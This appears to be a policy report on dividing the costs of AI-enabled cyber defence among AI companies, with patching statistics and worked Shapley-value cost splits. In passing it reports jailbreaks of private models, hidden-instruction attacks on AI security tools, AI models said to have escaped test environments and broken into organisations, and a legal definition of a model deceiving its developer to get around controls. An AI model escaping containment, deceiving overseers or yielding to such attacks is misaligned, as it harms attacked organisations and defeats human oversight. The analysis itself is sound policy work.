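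The share of the cost one could attribute to Anthropic depends partly on how soon other labs would have reached the same level. If they would have done so within months, Anthropic's leave-one-out cost is only the extra cost of facing the problem that much earlier.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The work has five steps:

- A model searches the code and lists suspected flaws.
- Somebody reproduces each one, judges how serious it is, and discards false alarms and duplicates.
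- The finder reports it privately to the maintainers, the programmers who look after the software.
- The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
- Everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

AI has made the first step cheap, but the others still take a lot of people's time. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
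| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its main limit is the number of people available to check the findings.

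AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to work without people. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models patch six complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine patches, and newer models have appeared since, but skilled engineers probably still have to review the more important patches.

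Installing a patch is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world (Ee and Kraprayoon, *Beyond Glasswing*, 2026). A hospital therefore has good reason to test a patch before installing it.

Waiting has become more dangerous, however, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They gave it security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about 1,000 dollars each. A maintainer who publishes a fix therefore makes it more urgent for everyone else to spend money installing it.

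### Who has paid so far

| Payer | Money, US dollars | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 million in donations | Up to 100 million in usage credits, free scans |
| OpenAI | No sum announced | Engineers' time, software subscriptions, usage credits |
| Frontier Model Forum | More than 10 million since 2023, for research and testing | Information sharing |
| US government | More than 40 million for hospital patching tools | Guidance and coordination |

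These amounts shouldn't be added together. Anthropic's donations are cash, the credits are promised up to a limit, and the government's figure is a research programme's budget, which will be spent over time.

The credits are for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations. The credits cover use of the model but not programmers' wages. They probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since companies normally charge more for a model than it costs to run. Once the credits run out, participants pay 25 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and 125 dollars per million that it writes.

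Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security programmes, received 2.5 million dollars of the cash, and the Apache Software Foundation received 1.5 million. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the same figures from the recipients' side. The donations weren't tied to the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has reported, but the 4 million dollars comes to about 790 dollars per flaw, enough for perhaps a day of a security engineer's time.

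OpenAI has put more emphasis on the later steps. In June it added a project for open-source software to its defence programme, Daybreak, as described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every flaw before reporting it, then write and test patches with the maintainers. Each selected project gets a week of an engineer's time. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects and 51 public reports of problems. This help seems more useful to a maintainer than a list of suspected flaws, but Anthropic has reached more projects, sending reports to 680.

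The Frontier Model Forum's 10 million dollars is a joint industry contribution, but it pays for studying AI risks, not for fixing software. The government programme that Ee and Kraprayoon describe is run by ARPA-H, a health research agency, and develops tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

Even so, public spending may have fallen overall. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University note that the federal government has cut resources for CISA, its main civilian cybersecurity agency, and argue that AI companies have filled a gap that the government should be filling. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

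### The work left with maintainers

In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsh review of Glasswing, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On these figures, about 4 per cent of the reports had led to a fix.

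Anthropic's figure of 629 patches would make the share about 12 per cent. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, explains the difference. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger.

VulnCheck also points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, but this is weaker evidence of a standstill than it seems. The same reviewer's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's September count of patches as 421, so by that measure maintainers had released 208 more by November. Garrity also counted 2,096 unfixed reports in September, so more than half of the 4,866 were new to the ledger. Anthropic generally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw (Garrity, 2026, *Observations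 on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*), so many of these reports may not have been overdue.

VulnCheck's complaint about who checks the reports is more convincing. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws Anthropic has reported went to maintainers without an outside check. Some maintainers had asked for everything, but they then had to do the checking that Anthropic would otherwise pay for.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could see results for, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of minor and medium flaws and required them to be made in public, because it was getting so many reports from all sources.

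Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the sixth or so that outside firms have checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Anthropic lowered some of its November totals after finding that many of its reports were duplicates. Anthropic's model also seems to exaggerate how serious the flaws are. Of the flaws that both it and maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3 per cent.

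Finders can save maintainers time by spending more of their own on checking flaws before reporting them. KIberblick's scanning service checks every flaw first, and KIberblick says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 it has reported. The sample is small and comes from an interested party, but it is plausible that checking helps get flaws fixed.

### Software companies, hospitals and utilities

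Companies that sell software have had to patch their own products too. In a May update, Anthropic said that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing. These companies don't have to publish what the work costs. KIberblick notes that flaws they find and patch quietly in their own products never appear in Anthropic's ledger, so the public figures leave out what may be a large part of the cost.

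Hospitals, utilities and other operators have to pay for installing patches and for the attacks that succeed anyway. *Who Pays?*, a CSIS analysis by Surnow, gives some examples. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid a $19 million ransom in 2026. After an earlier data breach, the credit company Equifax lost $221.5 million in the short term, paid at least $575 million in settlements and had to spend at least $1 billion on better security.

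Only the last of these Equifax amounts is clearly a defence cost, since the others are losses from an attack. The breach also happened well before models like Mythos Preview existed. Surnow's examples help us judge how much operators could have to spend, but not how much of that spending AI has made necessary.

Small organisations may be hit hardest. For the first two months, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, and when Anthropic expanded access to about 200, most were still large companies. Meserole expects that as AI makes attacks cheaper, attackers will turn to small hospitals and water utilities that weren't previously worth the effort. Free access wouldn't necessarily solve this. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that these organisations often lack the staff to use a powerful model safely and would need engineers to help them.

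The law currently leaves much of the cost with the attacked organisation, which Surnow notes is typically the one held liable. After a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, for example, several government bodies sued the company for failing to protect consumers' data. The software company SolarWinds wasn't held liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its product, and the law is still unsettled on whether an AI company would be liable for what attackers do with its model.

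### The open letter on cyber defence

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks, insurers and security companies. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the letter came after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into several organisations.

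The signatories divide the work among four groups:

- All organisations should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for their leaders and fix weaknesses in their own software (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)).
- Technology and security companies should make AI-powered defences available to the operators of critical infrastructure.
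- Frontier labs should provide access to their models, with training and support, and make sure that people can trace what AI agents do.
- Governments should spend more on cybersecurity, share information about threats and coordinate the response to attacks.

The last three come from a summary in MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026). The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) adds that labs should offer their best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers.

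The letter doesn't divide the cost. A lab could give access away or sell it, which would make a large difference to a hospital's budget. The groups also overlap. Microsoft, for example, has its own software to fix, sells security products and runs other companies' models in its cloud. This overlap matters little in a statement of intentions, but a law that charged each group would need a rule for companies that belong to more than one.

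### How hacking ability reaches attackers

Attackers can get AI help through frontier labs, open releasers, hosts or deployers. A lab that keeps its weights private can refuse customers and block dangerous requests, but neither measure is perfect. CSIS notes that attackers can jailbreak a private model, or talk it out of its restrictions. Surnow mentions reports that people used Mythos Preview without permission. Meserole says groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all used advanced AI agents in their operations.

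A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, and users can easily remove any restrictions. In October, Lee and Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed as well on hacking tasks as the leading private models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups used different tests and models, so October's figure doesn't mean that the gap had widened again.

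By either estimate, keeping a powerful model private gives defenders about half a year to prepare. That is enough time to write many patches, but probably not enough for every hospital to install them. A developer that releases a model openly may therefore add a lot to the defence cost even if the model can do little that the best models can't, because it gives the same ability to people a frontier lab would have turned away.

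Publishing weights also has benefits. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that users can run the models privately, adapt them and save money. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company might need such a model for its own defence.

The two routes are also connected. Meserole warns that developers can train a model on a more powerful model's answers, which passes on much of the stronger model's ability but not its safeguards. If a developer then publishes the new model's weights, the frontier lab that built the stronger model has contributed to the result without agreeing to it. Anyone dividing the defence costs would have to decide whether the lab should pay for that contribution.

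Cloud hosts can supply both restricted and open-weight models. Participants in Glasswing can use Mythos Preview through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an attacker without powerful computers could rent a host's computers to run an open-weight model. Hosts can watch for misuse and close accounts, but they can't stop people from misusing a model on their own machines.

Deployers can give attackers new openings as well as new tools. CSIS describes attackers who turn an AI security product against its owner by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of attackers who slipped password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agents rely on. Both problems depend on how a company builds its product, so the quality of the underlying model might make little difference to the cost.

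It is often impossible to tell whether an attacker used a private or an open-weight model. In October 2026, maintainers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees this as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But defenders use the same models to search for flaws, so a wave of disclosures could come from the work of attackers or defenders, using either kind of model.

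### Arguments about voluntary payment

The best argument for voluntary payment is speed. Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced its project, and Trail of Bits engineers were proposing patches in the first week of OpenAI's project. A levy would have taken far longer to pass and collect. Some results were also clearly useful. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before a hacking contest, and five of the six registered attempts on Firefox were then withdrawn.

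Critics suspect that publicity has shaped these projects. Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's reviews, wondered whether Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign, and noted that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. A successful defence project would also leave attackers with few flaws to exploit, so the low count isn't strong evidence of hype. VulnCheck has its own commercial interest, since it sells data about software flaws.

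The companies also gain from the projects. Surnow observes that Anthropic both poses the largest threat to cybersecurity and sells the main solution, and that its valuation and the demand for its models rose after it announced Mythos Preview. Recipients of free credits may start paying when the credits run out. The gifts can still do a lot of good, but a company has more reason to give away its own product than to pay hospital staff to install updates at night.

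This seems a bigger problem than publicity. Ji and Lohn welcome the companies' efforts, but argue that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI, and that the hard part is getting patches to work in fragile systems that have to run around the clock. Companies that don't join voluntary projects also pay nothing towards them, however much those companies add to the cost of defence.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could spend cash on whichever step was furthest behind, including installation. Anthropic's announcement doesn't propose how much each member would pay.

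## A worked division of an AI defence bill

A public body that paid for patching would have to decide how much to collect from each AI company. Suppose it has to collect 100 million dollars from four of them: a frontier lab (F), an open releaser (O), a host (H) and a deployer (D). We invented the bill and all the costs behind it so that we can change one assumption at a time and see who pays more.

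Nobody appears to have published a proposal for dividing AI defence costs by Shapley value, but several proposals are similar. *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide credit for AI companies' income. Mulligan argues that the companies deserve only part of this income because their models also rely on public data and on algorithms that other people invented.

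*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes dividing liability for AI harms according to how far each party's deliberate choices shaped the harmful output. It suggests borrowing from the US Superfund programme, where a polluter that thinks it owes less has to prove it. The proposal has no formula for the shares.

Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that frontier AI companies should jointly pay for catastrophic damages that one of them can't afford. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, use game theory to study who defends against attacks. In their simulations, subsidies for organisations that always use strong defences reduce successful attacks, but the paper doesn't cover which AI companies should fund the subsidies.

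### Model 1: defences that overlap

Suppose defences against the most dangerous attackers also stop all weaker ones. Society would spend 10 million dollars on defence if only D's product existed, 20 million if only H's service existed, 60 million if only F's model existed and 100 million if only O's model existed. O's figure is the highest because open weights are easier to misuse than a private model.

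This is an airport game, with layers of defence in place of stretches of runway. The Shapley value divides the cost of each layer equally among the companies that make it necessary. In million dollars:

| Layer of defence | Cost | D | H | F | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for D | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Extra for H | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Extra for F | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
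| Extra for O | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 2.5 | 5.83 | 25.83 | 65.83 |

The nucleolus gives similar results, changing O's bill by only about 2 million dollars. Under the formula in Thomson, D pays the smallest of 10 ÷ 2, 20 ÷ 3 and 60 ÷ 4, which is 5 million. H then pays the smaller of (20 − 5) ÷ 2 and (60 − 5) ÷ 3, which is 7.5 million. F pays (60 − 12.5) ÷ 2, or 23.75 million, and O pays the remaining 63.75 million.

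The core is a sensible test here because the four stand-alone costs add up to 190 million and sharing the defences saves money. D may pay at most 10 million, D and H together at most 20 million, and D, H and F together at most 60 million. Both divisions meet these limits.

This model suits software patches fairly well, since a patch that closes a flaw stops both strong and weak attackers. It suits other defences less well. A hospital that patched its servers because of O's model might still need to train its staff to recognise fake emails written with D's product. The threats would then no longer lie on a single scale, and the more expensive defence wouldn't remove the need for the cheaper one.

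H's 20 million is also hard to interpret, because a host without any models creates no threat. The figure makes sense only if H would have offered something dangerous anyway, such as older models from companies outside the group.

The most important judgement is whether O or F comes last in the order. O's model is easier to misuse, but F's may be more capable. If officials thought capability mattered more and swapped the two figures, F would owe 65.83 million dollars and O 25.83 million. Each company's share would change by 40 million dollars, about 20 times the effect of switching to the nucleolus.

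### Model 2: costs that arise only in combination

Now suppose most of the defence is needed against attacks that use more than one company's technology. Criminals trick F's private model into helping them, and defending against this costs 20 million dollars. Others run O's model on their own computers, which adds another 20 million. Attackers without powerful computers rent H's to run O's model, which adds 30 million. The last 30 million pays for defence against attacks through a coding tool that D built on O's model and runs on H's computers.

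| Companies the cost depends on | Cost | F | O | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| O and H | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| O, H and D | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 10 |

As with supply-chain emissions, the Shapley value splits each cost equally among the companies it depends on.

The core doesn't work here because it caps each company's payment at its stand-alone cost:

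| | F | O | H | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out cost | 20 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 190 |

The body could therefore collect at most 40 million of the 100 million it needs. Model 1 has the opposite pattern, with stand-alone costs of 190 million and leave-one-out costs of 40 million. The totals match exactly by coincidence, but the pattern reverses because stand-alone costs together exceed the bill when contributions overlap and fall short of it when costs arise only in combination.

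For joint wrongdoing, Dehez and Ferey reverse the limits, so that each party pays at least its stand-alone cost. These reversed limits suit model 2 better, and the Shapley value meets them. No division of the bill could meet them in model 1, where the minimum payments would add up to 190 million.

The reversed limits are also easy to check. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) collects results on games made up of separate items, none of them negative. In such games, a division meets the limits exactly when it splits each item, in any proportion, among the players that the item depends on. Officials therefore only need to make sure that no company pays for a cost that would have arisen without it, rather than examine all 15 coalitions.

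In this model, the ordinary nucleolus charges F 20 million, O 50 million and H 30 million. Oddly, it charges D nothing, although 30 million of the bill depends on D. H alone would cost nothing, and the other three companies without H would cost 40 million. If H pays 30 million, each side pays 30 million more than it would cost separately, and any other charge would increase that excess for one of them. The same reasoning sets O's payment at 50 million, and nothing is left for D to pay.

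Model 2 fits best when records show which companies' products the attackers used, and when each of those companies would have been hard to replace. If two hosts had offered O's model and either would have been enough, each host would pay 7.5 million, for a total of 15 million instead of the 25 million that H pays alone. O's bill would rise to 52.5 million and D's to 12.5 million, because they would be harder to replace than either host.

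A real bill would probably contain costs of both kinds. Since the Shapley value is additive, officials could divide each part separately and add the results. If half of the bill followed model 1 and half model 2, F would pay 22.92 million, O 55.42 million, H 15.42 million and D 6.25 million. Officials would also have to test each part separately, because the core of the combined bill would require H to pay at least 30 million and at most 10 million. With the limits reversed, the requirements on F would be equally impossible to meet.

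### Model 3: an open model built from a private one

Suppose O built its model from F's, perhaps by training it on F's answers, and couldn't have made it otherwise. Without F, there would have been no model for O to publish, H to run or D to build on. Every cost in model 2 then also depends on F:

| Companies the cost depends on | Cost | F | O | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
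| F and O | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| F, O and H | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| F, O, H and D | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 100 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

The companies now form a chain like the driver, the doctor and the clinic, with F in the driver's place. F's bill rises by 27.5 million dollars, while O saves 17.5 million, H 7.5 million and D 2.5 million. F's bill therefore more than doubles, and the other three companies all gain, if officials decide against F on a single disputed fact about how O trained its model.

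The core is even more clearly empty than in model 2, since the stand-alone costs add up to only 20 million of the 100 million bill. The reversed limits can still be met, but they let F pay anything from 20 million to the whole bill, so officials can't use them to judge whether 47.5 million is too much.

If officials couldn't settle the question, they could average the two models, weighting each by its probability. With a 40 per cent chance that O's model depended on F's, F would pay 31 million. This might be a reasonable compromise, but F would pay 11 million too much if O had worked independently, and 16.5 million too little if it hadn't.

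The model also doesn't account for whether F agreed. A lab that licensed its model to O and a lab whose answers O copied against its wishes would both owe 47.5 million. A weighted Shapley value could separate these cases by giving F less weight in the costs that came through O's model. With half the weight of the other companies, F would pay about 37 million. With no weight, it would pay 20 million, as in model 2. The law may already be moving towards a similar distinction. Hilbert notes that Google remained a defendant in a case about a chatbot linked to a teenager's suicide, even though it hadn't deployed the chatbot, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks.

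It is also unclear why the chain should start with F. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a health-care app that depends on at least four contributors, and adds that others may supply computing power, data and services. If officials decided that every cost also depended on the company that made F's chips, that company would owe about 30 million dollars, as much as F. Mulligan's argument about public data and algorithms leads to a similar problem, because if the public made a necessary contribution to every model, the Shapley value would charge the public for part of the defence too. Model 3 is usable only if the law sets how far back the chain goes.

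### What the shares leave out

These divisions reflect how careful a company was only where its care reduced the cost. Suppose H ignored repeated warnings about attackers on its service. In model 2, giving H twice the weight of the others would raise its bill from 25 to 35 million dollars and lower O's to 37.5 million and D's to 7.5 million. F would still pay 20 million, because no other company shares its only cost. O also has 20 million in costs that no other company shares, so it would pay at least that much however careful it had been.

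Weights of zero cause another problem. If officials gave O a weight of zero in model 1 because it had taken every reasonable precaution, there would be nobody else to pay the last 40 million. Thomson describes a solution that uses a second set of weights when everyone left has a weight of zero, but O would still pay the 40 million. A legislature that wanted to exempt careful companies would have to find the money elsewhere.

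Profit doesn't affect the shares either. F might earn a thousand times as much as O and still owe less than half as much in model 2. Thomson mentions profits as a possible reason to treat runway users unequally, and weights could reflect them, but in model 2 even very large weights would leave F's bill at 20 million. Charging F more because it is rich would make it pay for costs that would have arisen without it. That may be good policy, but a legislature would do better to defend it as a tax on profits.

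Ability to pay matters most when a company can't pay its share. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), American law usually divides a missing share in proportion to what the others already owe, and rarely equally. If O couldn't pay its 45 million in model 2, the three possible methods would give:

| Method | F | H | D | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing shares | 36.4 | 45.5 | 18.2 | 0 |
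| Equally | 35 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Separately for each cost | 20 | 45 | 15 | 20 |

The first two methods collect the whole bill but make F pay for attacks that had nothing to do with it. The last method avoids this but leaves hospitals to cover 20 million themselves. Friedman's joint liability could fill such a gap if O counted as a frontier company, and F would then have a reason to watch what O released. But the plan is meant for much larger losses. Lawfare compares them with those from the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars.

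Defensive benefits are easier to include if they reduce the bill. If hospitals also use O's model to find flaws in their own software, and this saves them 12 million dollars, the bill falls to 88 million and O's share falls from 45 to 33 million. If the hospitals need H's computers to run the model, O's and H's shares each fall by 6 million instead. Benefits that don't reduce the bill are harder to credit. If O's share were cut by the same 12 million because its model had helped medical researchers, the hospitals' costs wouldn't fall and somebody else would have to pay the difference.

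Applying weights for fault to credits as well as costs can reward carelessness. Suppose H and D jointly offer a free patching tool that saves 12 million dollars. With equal weights, each gets 6 million off its bill. If H has double weight because it was careless elsewhere, it gets 8 million off. Dehez explains that a higher weight can have this unintended effect when some items are negative. It would be better to divide such savings equally and apply the weights for fault only to the costs.

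### How each company might argue

F's best argument for model 2 is that 20 million dollars is both its stand-alone cost and its leave-one-out cost. Any other charge would either subsidise F or make F subsidise someone else. F would object to model 3 because that model charges F for a copy F may have tried to prevent. I would find that objection persuasive if O had copied F's answers secretly, but much less so if F had sold O access knowing what O planned to do.

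The others could reply that F should pay more even in model 2. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. F's resources would probably justify a large share, but F could have done little to prevent attacks that used only O's model.

O might accept model 3, which cuts its bill to 27.5 million dollars. O's best objection to paying 45 million under model 2 is that most of the money is for attacks that somebody else could have stopped. *Responsibility follows control* argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices, which for an open model may include the people who connect it to data and tools. Hilbert likewise thinks that adequate warnings could move responsibility from an open model's developer to those who deploy and use it. He also notes that open models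 can help when private ones refuse a request for safety reasons.

But O did control the important choice of whether to publish. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop, includes the suggestion that open models should face stricter tests before release than private ones, because developers can do less about misuse afterwards. The fact that the model was free doesn't help O either. According to Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the idea that open-source developers are immune from liability relies on a discredited theory that charities shouldn't have to pay for the harm they do. O therefore has a weak case for paying nothing, though it has a good case for a credit when its model helps defenders.

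H can defend its 25 million dollars as a fair price for the attacks that needed its computers, since it pays nothing when people run O's model at home. H's best objection to the charge is that attackers could easily have gone elsewhere. If a second host was running the same attacks, the calculation with two hosts supports a much smaller bill for H. H's case is less appealing if the second host was only a possibility, because H would then be asking for a discount on the grounds that somebody else might have behaved just as badly.

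How much H could have known also depends on the service it provides. Partnership on AI points out that hosts that run models for their users may be able to monitor misuse much as app developers do. A host that only stores files for download can remove a dangerous model but can't see what people do with copies they have downloaded. This difference seems to be one of the better reasons to use weights.

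D has the smallest bill in model 2, all of it for attacks through its own tool. D could still object that it had no say in how O trained the model or how H ran it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that owning the finished product shouldn't by itself make a company responsible for layers of the system it can't control. But it also notes that EU law treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider.

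D's argument would therefore be much weaker if it had removed O's safeguards to make the tool more useful. Hilbert would reduce the original developer's liability in that case and increase the deployer's. If D had four times the weight of either O or H, it would pay 20 million dollars instead of 10 million. No set of weights could raise its bill above 30 million, the full cost of the attacks that depended on its tool.

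## What information a fair split would need

In the worked example, officials knew what society would have spent on defence with any combination of the four companies. For a real bill, they would have to estimate these costs, and the number of estimates grows very quickly with the number of companies. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each estimate costs 50,000 dollars.

| Players | Coalition costs to estimate | Price of the estimates |
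|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 750,000 dollars |
| 10 | 1,023 | 51 million dollars |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 54 trillion dollars |

Sampling joining orders would reduce the number of combinations of companies to evaluate, but officials can observe only the one in which all the companies released their products. Even there, they can see what hospitals spend on security but not how much of it AI made necessary. They would have to estimate what hospitals would have spent if none of the companies had existed, and subtract that from what they actually spent.

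Some estimates matter more than others. Suppose officials put one coalition's cost 12 million dollars too high in a game with four players. The Shapley values then change as follows, in million dollars:

| Cost that is 12 million too high | Each member pays | Each other company pays |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 3 more | 1 less |
| Two companies | 1 more | 1 less |
| Three companies | 1 more | 3 less |
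| All four | 3 more | – |

Officials should therefore be most careful when estimating the total cost, the four stand-alone costs and the four costs with one company missing. The American water planners' method uses the same nine figures. Rougher estimates will do for the costs of the six pairs.

### Who holds the facts

The coalition costs depend on six kinds of fact. In the table, "uplift" means how much a model adds to what attackers could do without it.

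| Fact | Who holds it | How well measured in 2026 | Who gains by distorting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending that AI caused | Hospitals, software companies, maintainers | Poorly, with few published figures and no agreed baseline | Victims by overstating it, AI companies by understating it |
| Model capability and uplift | Developers, testing institutes | Capability fairly well, uplift to real attackers poorly | Developers by understating their own, rivals by overstating it |
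| Which model served in an attack | Labs and hosts for use on their servers, otherwise often only the attacker | Patchily | Any company that can blame another's model |
| Whether one model derives from another | The developer that trained the later model | Well if the developer declares it, otherwise poorly | The original lab by hiding it, the others by alleging it |
| Downloads and hosted use | Hosts, labs | Hosted use well, use after download hardly at all | Releasers and hosts by undercounting |
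| Deployer safeguards | Deployers, sometimes their auditors | Poorly outside tests | Deployers by overstating them |

Better capability tests would solve only part of the problem. The best open-weight models trail private ones by roughly half a year on hacking tasks, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that lag, or a test score, into dollars of hospital spending.

Reed and colleagues point out that no company in the supply chain fully understands how the system works. Companies probably don't share what they know about risks for commercial reasons, and some don't realise they have created a risk. AI agents make this worse because they can bring in other AI models as assistants, so an attack might involve a model the attacker never chose.

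Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that regulators should require critical information to flow up and down the chain. Brown draws a comparison with Brazil, where agencies were studying electronic tax receipts as a way to trace illegally mined gold. A regulator could similarly require a record of the models and data behind each AI product, but it would have to decide where the record stops. Brown cites a count of more than 130 software libraries underneath Caffe, an older toolkit for building AI. If each library were a player, the number of coalitions would have 40 digits.

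### Evidence about attacks and copied models

Frontier labs publish much of the best evidence about how attackers use AI, because they can log what people ask models running on their servers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. This evidence ties a particular model to particular attacks, a link most victims couldn't establish themselves. But Anthropic didn't name the victims or estimate what they spent afterwards. The group also relied on ordinary open-source hacking tools, whose developers might count as players.

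Anyone can run a downloaded model on a private computer without the developer learning how it is used. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage records, since one copy may serve thousands of people while another may never be used.

This gap could badly distort a bill. Suppose attackers used F's private model in 30 attacks and O's open model in 70, and all the attacks cost the same. If investigators identify the model in 24 of the attacks that used F's model but only 7 of those that used O's, F's model accounts for 77 per cent of the identified attacks, although its true share is 30 per cent. A levy based on this evidence would also give F a reason to search less hard for misuse, or to stop publishing what it finds. Independent investigations of a random sample of attacks would help, mainly by showing how often the model remains unknown.

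Evidence about where a model came from matters at least as much, since F pays 27.5 million dollars more in model 3 than in model 2. If a developer modifies an open model and publishes the result, investigators can often compare the two models' weights, because modest further training leaves most weights close to their original values. If they can't see one model's weights, they can ask both models the same questions and check whether the answers are more alike than those of unrelated models.

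Comparing answers is less convincing as evidence that a developer trained one model on another's output, because models can also resemble each other when their developers used similar public data, which now includes a lot of AI-written text. Suppose officials test 200 open models, of which 20 learned from F's answers. A test that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 18 models correctly and 9 wrongly, so a third of the accusations would be false.

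Tests of likeness also can't show whether F agreed. F's logs might show millions of systematic requests from one customer, and O's training records could settle the matter if O kept them and handed them over.

### What California and New York collect

Two state laws require AI developers to report certain incidents. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

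The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a critical safety incident in the same way. It means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test meant to provoke this
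- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of property damage.

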